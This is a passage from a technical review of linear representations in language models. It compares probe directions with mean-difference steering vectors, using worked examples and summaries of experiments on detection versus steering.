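The coordinates of a model's final hidden states are quite arbitrary. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that transforming all these states by an invertible matrix, and undoing the effect in the unembedding matrix, leaves every probability unchanged. Training on next-token predictions therefore gives no reason to prefer one set of coordinates there. The coordinates inside the model are somewhat less arbitrary, because the normalisation steps depend on the Euclidean length of a hidden state. But that doesn't make Euclidean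 length a good measure of how much an edit changes the meaning.

### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues propose basing the inner product on which concepts can vary independently, which they call causally separable. Gender and language are causally separable because each of their four combinations has a word ("king", "queen", "roi" and "reine"). English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word cannot be changed into both French and Russian at once. An inner product is causal if it makes the directions of causally separable concepts perpendicular.

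In their theory, each concept has two directions at the final layer. The reading direction is shared by differences between unembedding rows, such as u(queen) − u(king) and u(woman) − u(man). The steering direction is shared by differences between hidden states, such as those for "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Adding the steering direction shifts the target concept without changing separable concepts. For this to work, the steering direction must have a positive dot product with the concept's own reading direction and a dot product of zero with the reading direction of every separable concept.

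An invented vocabulary of four words shows the difference. Let the rows be (0, 0) for "king", (1, 0) for "queen", (1, 1) for "roi" and (2, 1) for "reine". The reading direction is (1, 0) for gender and (1, 1) for language. These are the changes in the logits:

| Vector added | king | queen | roi | reine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading direction for gender, (1, 0) | 0 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Steering direction for gender, (1, −1) | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |

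If all four words are initially equally likely, adding either the reading direction or the steering direction raises the probability of a feminine word from 50 to 73 per cent. The reading direction also raises the probability of a French word from 50 to 73 per cent, but the steering direction leaves it unchanged. If HDMI were used to replace "king" with "queen", it would add the reading direction.

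A causal inner product converts a reading direction into a steering direction through a matrix M, and Park and colleagues estimate M from the unembedding matrix. They assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across a randomly chosen word of the vocabulary, so that learning that a word is French, for example, reveals little about its gender. They then use

M = Cov(u)⁻¹

the inverse covariance of the unembedding rows, with every word counted equally. For the four invented words, Cov(u) is [0.5, 0.25; 0.25, 0.25], its inverse is [4, −4; −4, 8], and multiplying by (1, 0) gives (4, −4), as it should. Their theorem actually permits a whole family of matrices, with one free number per dimension, and they set all of these to 1 because no principle picks out other values.

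This approach also avoids a weakness of trained probes. If French texts were disproportionately about men, a language probe could pick up on gender, but the difference between the rows for "roi" and "king" would not reflect that imbalance.

Finding right angles between concepts in a real model is poor evidence that the concepts fit the theory. According to Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, later work weakened the evidence that separable concepts are at right angles, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles anyway. Multiplying by an inverse covariance can produce the same effect. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* likewise reports finding the predicted right angles practically everywhere, even where they should not occur. Lee and colleagues add that the theory covers only the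 last layer. These problems do not affect the calculation with four words.

### Dual steering

The causal inner product uses one matrix for every context and controls differences between logits. Each word's probability depends on all the logits, so an edit can hold some of those differences fixed and still shift probability to unrelated words. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the size of an edit by how much it changes the model's predictions.

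Adding a multiple of w is the shortest way, in Euclidean distance, to give a hidden state a chosen probe score c. Their alternative, dual steering, looks among all hidden states with that score for the one whose next-token probabilities P are closest to the original probabilities P₀, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P₀‖P) = Σ P₀(y) log (P₀(y) / P(y))

To find it, let φ(h) be the average of the unembedding rows, weighted by the probabilities that the model assigns at h. Apart from a constant, the divergence is

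log Σ exp(u(y)·h) − φ(h₀)·h

and its gradient is φ(h) − φ(h₀). At the smallest value on the surface w·h = c, the gradient must be perpendicular to the surface, which makes it a multiple of w. The edited state h′ therefore satisfies

φ(h′) = φ(h₀) + t·w

for some number t. Dual steering adds the probe direction to the average output vector φ instead of to the hidden state.

For example, a vocabulary of three words could have the rows (−1, 0) for "father", (1, 0) for "mother" and (0, 1) for "friend". A probe for gender has the direction (1, 0). The first entry of φ is the probability of "mother" minus that of "father", and the second is the probability of "friend". Adding a multiple of (1, 0) to φ therefore does not change the probability of "friend".

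| Stage | Hidden state | father | mother | friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (−2, 0) | 86.7% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Halfway, ordinary steering | (0, 0) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Halfway, dual steering | (0, −1.33) | 44.1% | 44.1% | 11.7% |
| End, both methods | (2, 0) | 1.6% | 86.7% | 11.7% |

Ordinary steering nearly triples the probability of "friend" along the way, although here both methods finish at the same point.

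The formula for φ(h′) requires only that a closest state exists. To prove that dual steering also best preserves everything unrelated to the concept, Park and colleagues need two strong assumptions. The probe has to be ideal, meaning that its score determines the probability of the concept at every possible hidden state, including those far from the training data. The model's probabilities also have to factorise. If "father" is three times as likely as "mother", then "uncle" must be three times as likely as "aunt", and the concept must have no bearing on neutral words such as "friend". The divergence then splits into two parts:

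D(P₀‖P) = m · D(concept) + D(everything else)

where m is the original probability of all the words that come in such pairs. Fixing the probe score fixes the first part, so minimising the whole minimises the second.

In practice, the method takes many small steps δ, each of which solves

(Cov(u | h) + αI) δ ∝ w

Here Cov(u | h) is the covariance of the unembedding rows, weighted by the model's current probabilities. With α = 0 and equal weights for all words, the conversion would be the same one the causal inner product uses. The small number α is needed because the covariance nearly vanishes in some directions when the model puts most of the probability on a few words. If one word had all the probability, the covariance would be zero and the step would be the same as in ordinary steering. The matrix depends on the context, so the method must update it at every step. To save computation,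 Park and colleagues use only the 20,000 most likely tokens out of about 262,000.

Tests of dual steering on Google's Gemma-3-4B covered several changes to verbs, including from the base form to the third person, and a change from English to French. One prompt ended "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", where likely continuations include "maintain" and "operate". During steering towards the third person, the ordinary method temporarily moved a good deal of probability to the word "to", while dual steering moved it directly to "maintains" and "operates". Across the test contexts, dual steering better preserved the total probability of the paired words, the distribution over everything unrelated to the concept, and the ranking within that distribution. These measures are close to what dual steering is designed to minimise, so part of its success follows from its design, as it did for HDMI.

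Park and colleagues used a mean difference, either of hidden states or of the φ vectors, as the vector w, so their experiments did not test a conventionally trained probe. When they added the mean difference of hidden states in the ordinary way, several concepts showed little unwanted change in the off-target distribution, although the ranking of words could still shift. One would hope for little unwanted change from this vector because it is already a displacement.

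Park and colleagues also tested whether their probes were ideal and found that they were not. At the same probe score, hidden states produced by dual steering usually led to a lower probability for the target concept than hidden states from real contexts did. Dual steering still preserved unrelated predictions better than ordinary steering, but the theorem assumes ideal probes, so it does not explain this result. The theorem also applies only to the softmax layer, and Park and colleagues leave the intermediate layers, where most steering takes place, to future research.

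### When the mean difference is the wrong direction

The case for the mean difference depends on other features having the same average in both classes. If plural examples tend to come from longer sentences, the mean difference includes a component for length, and steering with it changes both plurality and length.

A probe direction can isolate a concept better than the difference between class averages does. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation encodes grammatical number, with class averages of 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 within each class. The second encodes sentence length, with the same averages but a standard deviation of 1, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated within each class. The mean difference is (2, 2), so adding it changes length as much as grammatical number. The probe direction given by the Fisher discriminant is proportional to (1, 0.04), only 2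 degrees from the pure direction for grammatical number, because length adds little information about the class once the first coordinate is known.

Better data can help. Marks and Tegmark combine statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" with their negations. A feature such as the close association between Paris and France correlates with truth in the plain statements and with falsehood in the negated ones, so it largely cancels out of the mean difference between true and false statements. The researcher still has to know which feature to cancel, as with Kumar and colleagues' results on balanced data.

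### Why an angle does not determine an effect

Even a large angle between two directions need not mean that they have different effects on the model. What matters is how the later layers respond. Take steps of length 1 along the mean difference and along the probe direction from the worked example, and suppose the model's output depends on a single linear combination of the two numbers, x₁ and x₂:

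| What the output depends on | Effect of mean difference | Effect of probe direction |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| x₁ − 0.9x₂ | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| x₁ + 0.9x₂ | 1.00 | 0.14 |

The angle is 42 degrees in every row, but the probe direction is weaker than the mean difference in one row, stronger in another and almost useless in the third. Angles are also hard to judge intuitively in high dimensions. The angle between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is usually within a degree or two of 90, so even 70 degrees would indicate a substantial relationship.

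The row in which the probe direction does best describes a plausible case. The later layers receive the same noise as the probe, and training the model to predict text could give them a similar tilt. The probe direction would then match the gradient that HDMI computes.

Critics of probes disagree about whether the model's own readout is the right direction to add. For Khorasani and colleagues, a probe direction is a worse edit the further it departs from that readout. On the geometric argument, even a perfect match would be the wrong thing to add, because a readout is not a displacement. The readout is the better choice for getting the largest change in the output from a small Euclidean push. To study what the model would have done with a plural subject, a researcher needs a hidden state like those that plural subjects produce, and the mean difference from well-balanced data is a better guide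 to that. Neither direction is guaranteed to steer best. In two of the three models that Sadeghi and Becker steered for sentiment, the part of a direction at right angles to the mean difference also contributed to the effect.

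## Experiments comparing directions that detect with directions that steer

The angle between a probe direction and a mean difference does not determine which of them steers better, so researchers have had to steer models with both. Sadeghi and Becker trace the comparison to two papers from 2023. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Kenneth Li, Oam Patel and colleagues compared a trained probe with the mean difference, as did Marks and Tegmark in the intervention experiments of *The Geometry of Truth*. Both groups found that the mean difference can steer better. Both papers were about truthfulness and compared only two directions, at a chosen steering strength.

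### Equal detection, unequal steering

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared detection with steering for 500 concepts. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 training answers that express it, and the model they planned to steer wrote 72 that do not. From these answers they computed a mean difference and trained a linear probe at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They tested detection on about 72 further passages per concept, including some that use a related word in a different sense.

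For the steering test, they added each direction to the hidden states at 14 strengths while the model answered ten instructions. A language model graded the answers on the same three points as HyperSteer's, and the steering score is again the harmonic mean of the grades. Wu and colleagues used five of the instructions to pick the best strength for each method and concept, and the other five to score it. These are averages over the four layers:

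| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The mean-difference direction and the probe direction detected concepts equally well, but the mean-difference direction steered about two and a half times as well and did better at all four layers. The probe direction also steered worse than a sparse autoencoder feature that detected the concept far less accurately.

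ReFT-r1 also uses a single direction per concept, but Wu and colleagues trained it jointly to detect the concept and to make the model write answers that express it. It detects as well as the probe and steers more than five times as well. One direction can therefore do both, but ordinary probe training doesn't favor such a direction over the many others that detect equally well.

There are reasons to be cautious about the benchmark's results. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so both the probe and the mean difference may partly encode which model wrote the text. Detection was also easy, since a classifier that only counts words reached an AUROC of 0.914. A vector trained solely to steer had the lowest steering score, 0.026, so a poor score may reflect how a method sets the steering strength as well as the direction it uses.

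### A path from probe to mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker also tested the directions in between. In the formula from the previous section, w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ, a larger λ brings the direction closer to the mean difference. They took 13 values of λ, plus the mean difference itself, and used each direction both to detect a concept and to steer towards it. They express λ in units of τ, the within-class variance averaged over the dimensions of the hidden state, because hidden states in different models have very different scales.

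The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, each at a layer a little before the middle. The truthfulness data were true and false answers to the TruthfulQA questions, and the sentiment data were 2,000 Yelp reviews. Half of each dataset was used to compute the directions and the other half to test them.

A direction can seem to steer well only because it disturbs the model more, so Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at strengths that produced equal side effects. They measured the side effect as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without steering, after 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences. They then recorded each direction's steering effect at the strength where this divergence reached a fixed value between 0.001 and 0.003 nats. For truthfulness, the steering effect is the change in the log-probability of the correct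 answer minus that of the most likely wrong answer. For sentiment, the prompt is the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the effect is the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones.

Detection was best near λ = τ in all six combinations of model and concept, with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98. The mean difference was worse at detection, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best much nearer the mean difference, at λ between 10τ and 316τ.

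The table gives each steering effect as a multiple of the effect of the mean difference. "Best on the path" is the direction that steered best on one half of the test data, and its score comes from the other half.

| Concept | Model | λ = τ | λ = τ, matched texts | Best on the path | Best on the path, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
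| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

For truthfulness in the main experiment, the direction at λ = τ, which detects best or nearly best, had only 21 to 64 per cent of the mean difference's steering effect. No direction on the path clearly steered better than the mean difference. For sentiment, however, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56 per cent better than the mean difference.

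Much of that gain seems to come from computing the directions on texts that differ from the steering prompts. In the main experiment, Sadeghi and Becker computed the sentiment directions from the first 120 words of each review but steered on prompts that contained only 24 of those words plus the closing phrase. When they computed the directions from the steering prompts, the gain vanished in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31 per cent in Qwen. Using a different kind of text apparently weakens the mean difference more than it weakens an intermediate direction. But the matched test also used shorter texts, so it does not fully isolate the cause.

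In Gemma's matched result for truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ, which was among the best detectors, steered 30 per cent better than the mean difference. The mean difference's effect had fallen from 0.56 to 0.19 nats once the prompt no longer told the model to answer cautiously. So the mean difference does not always steer better than the probe. But in all six combinations, with either set of texts, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best detecting direction was.

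The same was true at other depths. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment at ten layers of each model with a coarser set of six directions. They marked every direction that scored within one standard error of the best, separately for detection and steering. They counted a case as a success if the range of good steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the range of good detection directions, even if the two overlapped. Of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, 59 were successes, and in 55 of those the ranges did not overlap. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer. The 60 cases share three models and two datasets, so they are much weaker evidence than 60 separate experiments would be.

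A simple calculation explains most of the pattern. It assumes that only the component of a push along the mean difference affects the model's answers. Near the best detector, the cosine between the direction and the mean difference was 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit on side effects allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as one along the mean difference. Multiplying the two gives a predicted effect 33 to 63 per cent as large as that of the mean difference. Across the 14 directions, the predicted and measured effects had a correlation of at least 0.91 in every combination. For Gemma, the measured effects were consistently larger than predicted, so the rest of the push evidently helped too.

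All these effects are modest. At the permitted side effect, the mean difference raised the truthfulness margin by 0.33 to 0.60 nats, which multiplies the odds of the correct answer against its closest rival by 1.4 to 1.8. An increase of that size may not change which answer the model ranks first. The main pattern held when the permitted side effect was set anywhere from a quarter to four times its original size. It also held when hidden states were rotated towards a direction instead of having the direction added to them, in the four combinations where rotation could reach the required side effect.

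Sadeghi and Becker say that their results concern directions computed from a formula, not trained probes. The two agree under ideal conditions, but a hidden state here has about 4,000 numbers, and the sentiment directions came from only 1,000 reviews. With so few examples, a logistic probe with little or no penalty on its weights moves towards the widest-margin boundary, as in Kumar and colleagues' example, and away from the formula's direction. AxBench did test a trained probe, over many more concepts, but didn't hold the side effect fixed, so neither experiment tests a trained probe at a fixed side effect.

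### A concept for which the probe steers well

The separation almost disappeared for a third concept, "unknown". Sadeghi and Becker asked each model 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset, six times each, and allowed it to answer "I don't know". They labelled a question "unknown" if none of the six answers was correct. They then steered towards "unknown" and counted how many wrong answers became abstentions, with separate counts for answers the model rarely repeated and answers it gave almost every time.

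| Increase in abstentions (percentage points) | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors, mean difference | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Uncertain errors, best detecting direction | 32 | 28 | 18 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Confident errors, mean difference | 5 | 4 | 2 |

In Qwen and Gemma, the direction that detects "unknown" steers about as well as the mean difference, possibly because of the labels. Between 68 and 92 per cent of the "unknown" examples were questions on which the model already abstained, so the probe largely learned to predict the behaviour that steering was meant to produce. A label such as "this answer is true" has no such direct link to what the model will write.

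### Carrying directions from one model to another

A direction from one model can't be used directly in another, because the models' hidden states differ in length and in coordinates. Sadeghi and Becker ran 12,800 neutral texts through each pair of models and fitted one linear map from the hidden states of model A to those of model B, and another from B to A. They used no concept labels to fit the maps.

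As a displacement, a steering vector δ goes through the forward map M and becomes Mδ. A probe w is a function, so to apply A's probe in model B, one sends B's hidden state h back through the reverse map N and scores the result:

w · (Nh) = (Nᵀw) · h

The probe for B is therefore Nᵀw. (Constant terms shift all the scores equally and don't matter.)

Three models and two concepts give twelve transfers. A transferred probe kept 81 to 91 per cent of the target model's own AUROC above chance. A transferred mean difference kept 44 to 93 per cent of the effect of the target model's own mean difference. In 11 of the 12 transfers, the mean difference kept a smaller share than the probe did.

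The comparison makes probes look somewhat better than they are, because an AUROC close to 1 barely changes when a probe gets moderately worse. When measured by the distance between the two classes, the probes kept 65 to 79 per cent of their separation and came out ahead in nine cases. Nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. The maps also fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text, so some of the loss in steering may come from the maps rather than from differences between the models.

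Using the wrong rule did much more damage. Probes transferred into Gemma using the rule for steering vectors kept at most 17 per cent of their performance. Gemma's mean differences had almost no effect in the other models when transferred using the rule for probes. These experiments directly support Yao and colleagues' point that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object.

Properties such as "unknown" need fresh labelling for each model. Transfer could avoid much of that work when the aim is detection, since a transferred probe for "unknown" kept 89 to 96 per cent of its above-chance performance. Transfer is less reliable for steering, because the transferred mean difference produced only 30 to 79 per cent of the gain in abstentions achieved with the target model's own direction.

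### Invented countries and code fences

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) report a sharper contrast between detection and steering in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. They asked Gemma-2-2B about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From the fifth layer on, a linear probe separated the 50 invented cases from 50 real ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Yet the model made up an answer to roughly 70 per cent of the questions about invented things.

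It is less certain exactly what the probe detects. The length of a name's vector, before any layer has processed it, identifies invented names with 83 per cent accuracy, presumably because it reflects how rare their tokens are. Galeone and colleagues reply that one attention head also separates obscure real things from famous ones, so the signal tracks how familiar a name is to the model. That is reasonable, but being unfamiliar with a name is not the same as representing the thing as nonexistent.

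They built a detection direction in two ways. The first used the mean difference between hidden states for invented and real cases. The second averaged the unembedding rows of five words that open a cautious answer ("I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It", "This") and subtracted the average for five that open a confident one ("The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo", "1"). They built a refusal direction in the second way, subtracting the average for "The", "Yes", "is" and "It" from the average for "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I".

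The cosine between the hand-picked detection direction and the refusal direction was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. For the mean difference, it was −0.06. In three other models, the cosine between the two hand-picked directions was between 0.13 and 0.20, and in Gemma-2-2B it was nearly the same before and after instruction tuning. Galeone and colleagues regard 0.12 as a small but real alignment, because two random directions in this model would have a cosine of about 0.02.

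The word lists alone could produce this number. "I" is on the positive side of both directions and "The" on the negative side of both, while "It" is on opposite sides. If all the words' rows were equally long and at right angles to one another, the cosine would be

(1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) / √(0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.11

Each 1/20 is the product of a word's weight in one list (1/5) and its weight in the other (1/4), and 0.4 and 0.5 are the squared lengths of the two directions. Real rows are not at right angles, so this is only a baseline. But Galeone and colleagues used the same lists for every model, so the agreement between models may come more from the lists than from anything the models have in common.

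The steering results are less clear-cut than the title suggests. Adding the mean difference failed, because the model refused less often and so made up more answers. But adding the hand-picked detection direction cut made-up answers from about 70 to 40 per cent of 100 invented cases, and the model refused none of 50 real ones. In a smaller test with 20 invented cases, two perpendicular directions had about the same effect: the model refused 12 cases without steering, 17 with the hand-picked detection direction, and 16 with the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to it.

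Galeone and colleagues also tilted the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. On 60 new invented cases, steering with the tilted direction raised refusals from 16 to 40, with one mistaken refusal among 55 real cases. They present the tilt as a partial bridge between detecting and steering. But on these cases they compared it only with no steering, not with the untilted direction, which had nearly as large an effect on the earlier set. In the 20-case test, the tilt added one refusal.

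Galeone and colleagues give output format as an example where one direction both detects and steers. When asked for JSON, a data format that begins with a curly bracket, Gemma-2-2B always wrapped its answer in the markers that set off a block of code. They subtracted the unembedding row for the code marker from the row for the bracket. Adding this direction in layers 20 to 25 removed the markers from every answer in a set of 32 simple arithmetic questions, and none of 100 random directions did so. The same direction also distinguished hidden states that led to code markers from those that did not.

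This direction is HDMI's edit for a source and a target token. It detects almost automatically, because near the last layer its dot product with a hidden state is roughly the margin between the two tokens. The difference between the means of the two kinds of hidden state was almost at right angles to this direction. The angle between separately built directions is therefore as wide for format as for invented names, even though the model's format is easy to steer, so Galeone and colleagues conclude that the cosine does not predict whether a behaviour can be steered.

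### Three cases where steering failed

In other experiments from 2026, researchers could read a property from a model's hidden states but gained nothing by steering along the corresponding direction. This may be because the direction was wrong, the steering was too weak or applied in the wrong place, or the model does not use the property for the behaviour in question.

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually gets right but sometimes gets wrong after a long chain of reasoning. A linear probe distinguished these "overthinking" errors from other errors with 71.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 66.7 per cent for always guessing the more common kind. Across 29 configurations with different directions, layers and strengths, steering did not reliably improve accuracy on 1,273 test questions,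 whether the direction came from probe weights or from differences between averages.

A weak push is an unlikely explanation here, because in the runs that Liu examined in detail, steering changed 38 to 56 per cent of the model's answers. It just damaged at least as many as it corrected. Adding a general direction from incorrect towards correct answers even lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. Nor does the direction seem irrelevant to the model. Removing the component along the overthinking direction cost 3.6 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. (The abstract attributes this result to LEACE, an established erasure method, but a footnote says that Liu used a simpler projection. A variant that adjusted for the covariance had a smaller effect that could be chance.)

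The remaining possible cause is the choice of direction, or perhaps the use of any fixed direction. Liu estimates that 88 per cent of the direction for an average type of error is common to errors in general, and suggests that steering along it disturbs reasoning the model needs. A small neural network that learned a separate edit for each hidden state raised accuracy by 2.8 points. But the label also describes the outcome of ten attempts at a question, so pushing the model towards the kind of state that precedes correct answers does not supply the correct answer.

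Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied a distinction from economics between settled losses and losses that exist only on paper. People tend to take more risk after a paper loss than after a settled one. In Gemma-3-4B, they computed a direction as the mean difference across 756 pairs of prompts, and the settled version scored higher along it in 91 per cent of new pairs. Steering along this direction barely affected how much money the model chose to bet. The median change was zero at every steering strength, and the average bet rose slightly whether they steered towards "settled" or towards "on paper".

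The model may well not use this property. Among matched prompts, larger differences along the direction did not go with larger differences in the bets, and that result does not depend on steering. But the steering method was also weak. Walsh and Barkett edited only one layer, at the final token. The settled and paper versions of the betting prompts differed by an average of 137 along the direction. The only push towards "on paper" in the betting test was of size 50, about a third of that difference if both figures are in the same units.

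They also ran a check that should have been easier, asking the model whether an outcome was settled or on paper. Steering the hidden state in opposite directions moved the share of "settled" answers only from 12 to 20 per cent, and the model was right about half the time even without steering. Some of these prompts repeated the instructions by mistake. Still, if steering hardly changes the model's answer to a direct question about the property, its failure to change a bet is weak evidence about how the model decides on bets.

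Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied Ouro, a model that runs its layers four times for every token. After 48 tokens of reasoning on a logic puzzle, before the model had stated any answer, a probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. Given a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same puzzle, the probe scored the correct one higher 74 per cent of the time. Kirin then tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction to make the model answer correctly more often, but none gave a consistent improvement. The seven included using a probe's weights, the mean difference between successful and unsuccessful answers, and vectors from small networks trained for the purpose.

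These tests are weak evidence about which explanation is right, because they were small, with only 12 held-out tasks in one case, and used directions from older probes rather than from the one that made the early predictions. Kirin compares the signal to a fuel gauge, which helps predict how a trip will end but doesn't add fuel if someone moves the needle. Consistent with that comparison, a language model that read only the first 48 tokens of text predicted success about as well as the probe. The probe may be detecting an effect of good reasoning rather than a cause of it.

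In all three studies the mean difference, or something close to it, failed along with the other directions. Choosing it over a probe direction helps only when some direction can change the behaviour.

### Predicting which properties can be steered

To predict whether steering will work, Galeone and colleagues propose checking whether the direction that steers a behaviour also detects it. Their format direction detected its behaviour almost perfectly, while their refusal direction separated invented from real things with an AUROC of only about 0.7. Liu suggests measuring how much of a direction is specific to the property. The figure was 0.999 for refusing harmful requests, where steering worked, and at most 0.21 for overthinking, where it failed. Each proposal rests on one success and one failure, and the two cases differ in many other ways that could explain the outcome.

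*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) used a broader test, with 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, all on one model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each steering vector was the difference between the mean activations for positive and negative examples of a behaviour. Steering was more reliable when these examples were better separated along the vector, and when the individual pairs of examples differed in similar directions. Detection therefore gives some information about steering, if it is measured along the steering vector itself and not along whichever direction detects best.

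However, a direction can steer a model without separating the classes well. In Sadeghi and Becker's main experiment, Gemma-3-12B's mean difference for truthfulness separated true answers from false ones with an AUROC of only 0.60. It still steered Gemma about as strongly as Qwen's mean difference steered Qwen, although Qwen's had an AUROC well above 0.60.

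## Whether a model uses one fixed direction for a concept

Probes, mean differences and most experiments that compare them assume that a concept has one direction in a given layer. If the direction that promotes a concept changes from sentence to sentence, no single vector can match it in all of them, however a researcher finds that vector. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) examines whether the direction changes by calculating the effect of a small push in each context separately.

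### What a small push does to a concept's probability

Like HDMI, their method starts from output tokens. They represent a concept by a list of tokens that express it, and measure how strongly the model expresses the concept by P, the total probability the model gives to the listed tokens. Let p(y) be the model's probability for token y, and let r(y) be 1 if y is on the list and 0 if not.

Adding a small vector v to a hidden state changes the logits by approximately Jv, where J is the Jacobian. Write Δz(y) for the change in the logit of y. The softmax responds only to differences between logits, so a token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average:

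Δp(y) ≈ p(y) · (Δz(y) − average Δz)

The average weights every token by its probability. Adding up the changes for the tokens on the list gives

ΔP ≈ Σ r(y) p(y) (Δz(y) − average Δz) = Cov(r, Δz)

which is the covariance, with the same weights, between being on the list and gaining in logit. Any covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

ΔP ≈ σ(Jv) · σ(r) · Corr(r, Jv)

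Shafran and Geva call the three factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Capacity is how much the push moves the logits relative to one another. Responsiveness equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the concept's probability before the push, so it doesn't depend on the push itself. It is largest when P is one half and close to zero when the concept is very unlikely or nearly certain. Alignment ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive if the logits that rise most tend to be those of the concept's tokens.

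Suppose a model has only three words to choose from, and gives "blue" 70 per cent, "green" 20 per cent and "red" 10 per cent. The concept is "green", and the last column is the rate at which its probability changes for a small push:

| Change in the logits of blue, green, red | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Change in P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | +0.16 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.40 | – | 0 |
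| 1, 1, 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.17 | +0.02 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.66 | 0.40 | −0.45 | −0.12 |

All four pushes raise the logit of "green" by the same amount, but the last one makes "green" less likely because it raises the logit of "blue" by more.

Shafran and Geva illustrate the factors with the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". They took a mean difference for "green", added it at one token at a time, and calculated the effect on the probability that the model ends the prompt with "green" (the wrong answer). Responsiveness is the same wherever they add the vector, because the prediction at the end is the same. Capacity was highest at the final token. But alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green", and the push at "green" had 3.2 times the effect. From these figures, capacity at "green" must have been about half of what it was at the end. (Shafran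 and Geva say that the final token had more than three times the capacity of earlier ones, so "green" was presumably an exception.)

The vector was the same at every token. What changed was how the rest of the computation responded to it.

### How many directions matter

The main experiments covered 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, at five depths in each model. GPT-4.1-mini completed 304 neutral openings, such as "The main takeaway is", once for each concept and once with no concept specified. Shafran and Geva used these texts to compute a mean difference and train a linear probe for every concept.

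Capacity can be written as √(vᵀGv), where G = JᵀFJ and F is the matrix that turns small changes in logits into changes in probability. The eigenvalues λ of G show how the model's sensitivity is spread over directions. Shafran and Geva summarise them by an effective number of directions,

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

which equals k if k directions matter equally and the others not at all. The median was between 23 and 47, depending on the model, or 0.7 to 1.2 per cent of the dimensions. It was lowest in early layers.

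They conclude that only a small subspace affects the output, but this measure doesn't support so strong a claim. With one eigenvalue of 10 and a thousand of 0.01, the effective number is 4, although half of the total sensitivity lies outside the leading direction. Random directions also had some effect. Mean differences had 90 per cent more capacity than random directions of the same length, and 26 per cent more than probe directions. Influence is concentrated, but a vector outside the leading 1 per cent can still affect the output.

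A gap of 26 per cent is also too small to explain by itself why the mean difference steered two and a half times as well as the probe in AxBench. A researcher can usually make up for low capacity by pushing harder. For a push of strength α, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately ½(α · capacity)². If one fixes that divergence at D, the formula for the effect becomes

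ΔP ≈ √(2D) · responsiveness · alignment

and capacity drops out. Sadeghi and Becker fixed the side effect in much this way, although they measured it on neutral texts, and the mean difference still usually won. On this account its advantage there came mostly from alignment. Capacity matters again once the push needed is so large that the approximation fails.

### What the context allows

To test responsiveness, Shafran and Geva steered at increasing strengths and recorded which tokens gained probability. As long as the text stayed reasonably fluent, about 94.5 per cent of the gains went to tokens that were in the top 2.5 per cent before steering. Random directions produced the same pattern, so the context, rather than the vector, seems to limit which tokens steering can promote.

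The limit is looser than it sounds, because 2.5 per cent of Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens is about 6,400, which will include most words that could sensibly come next.

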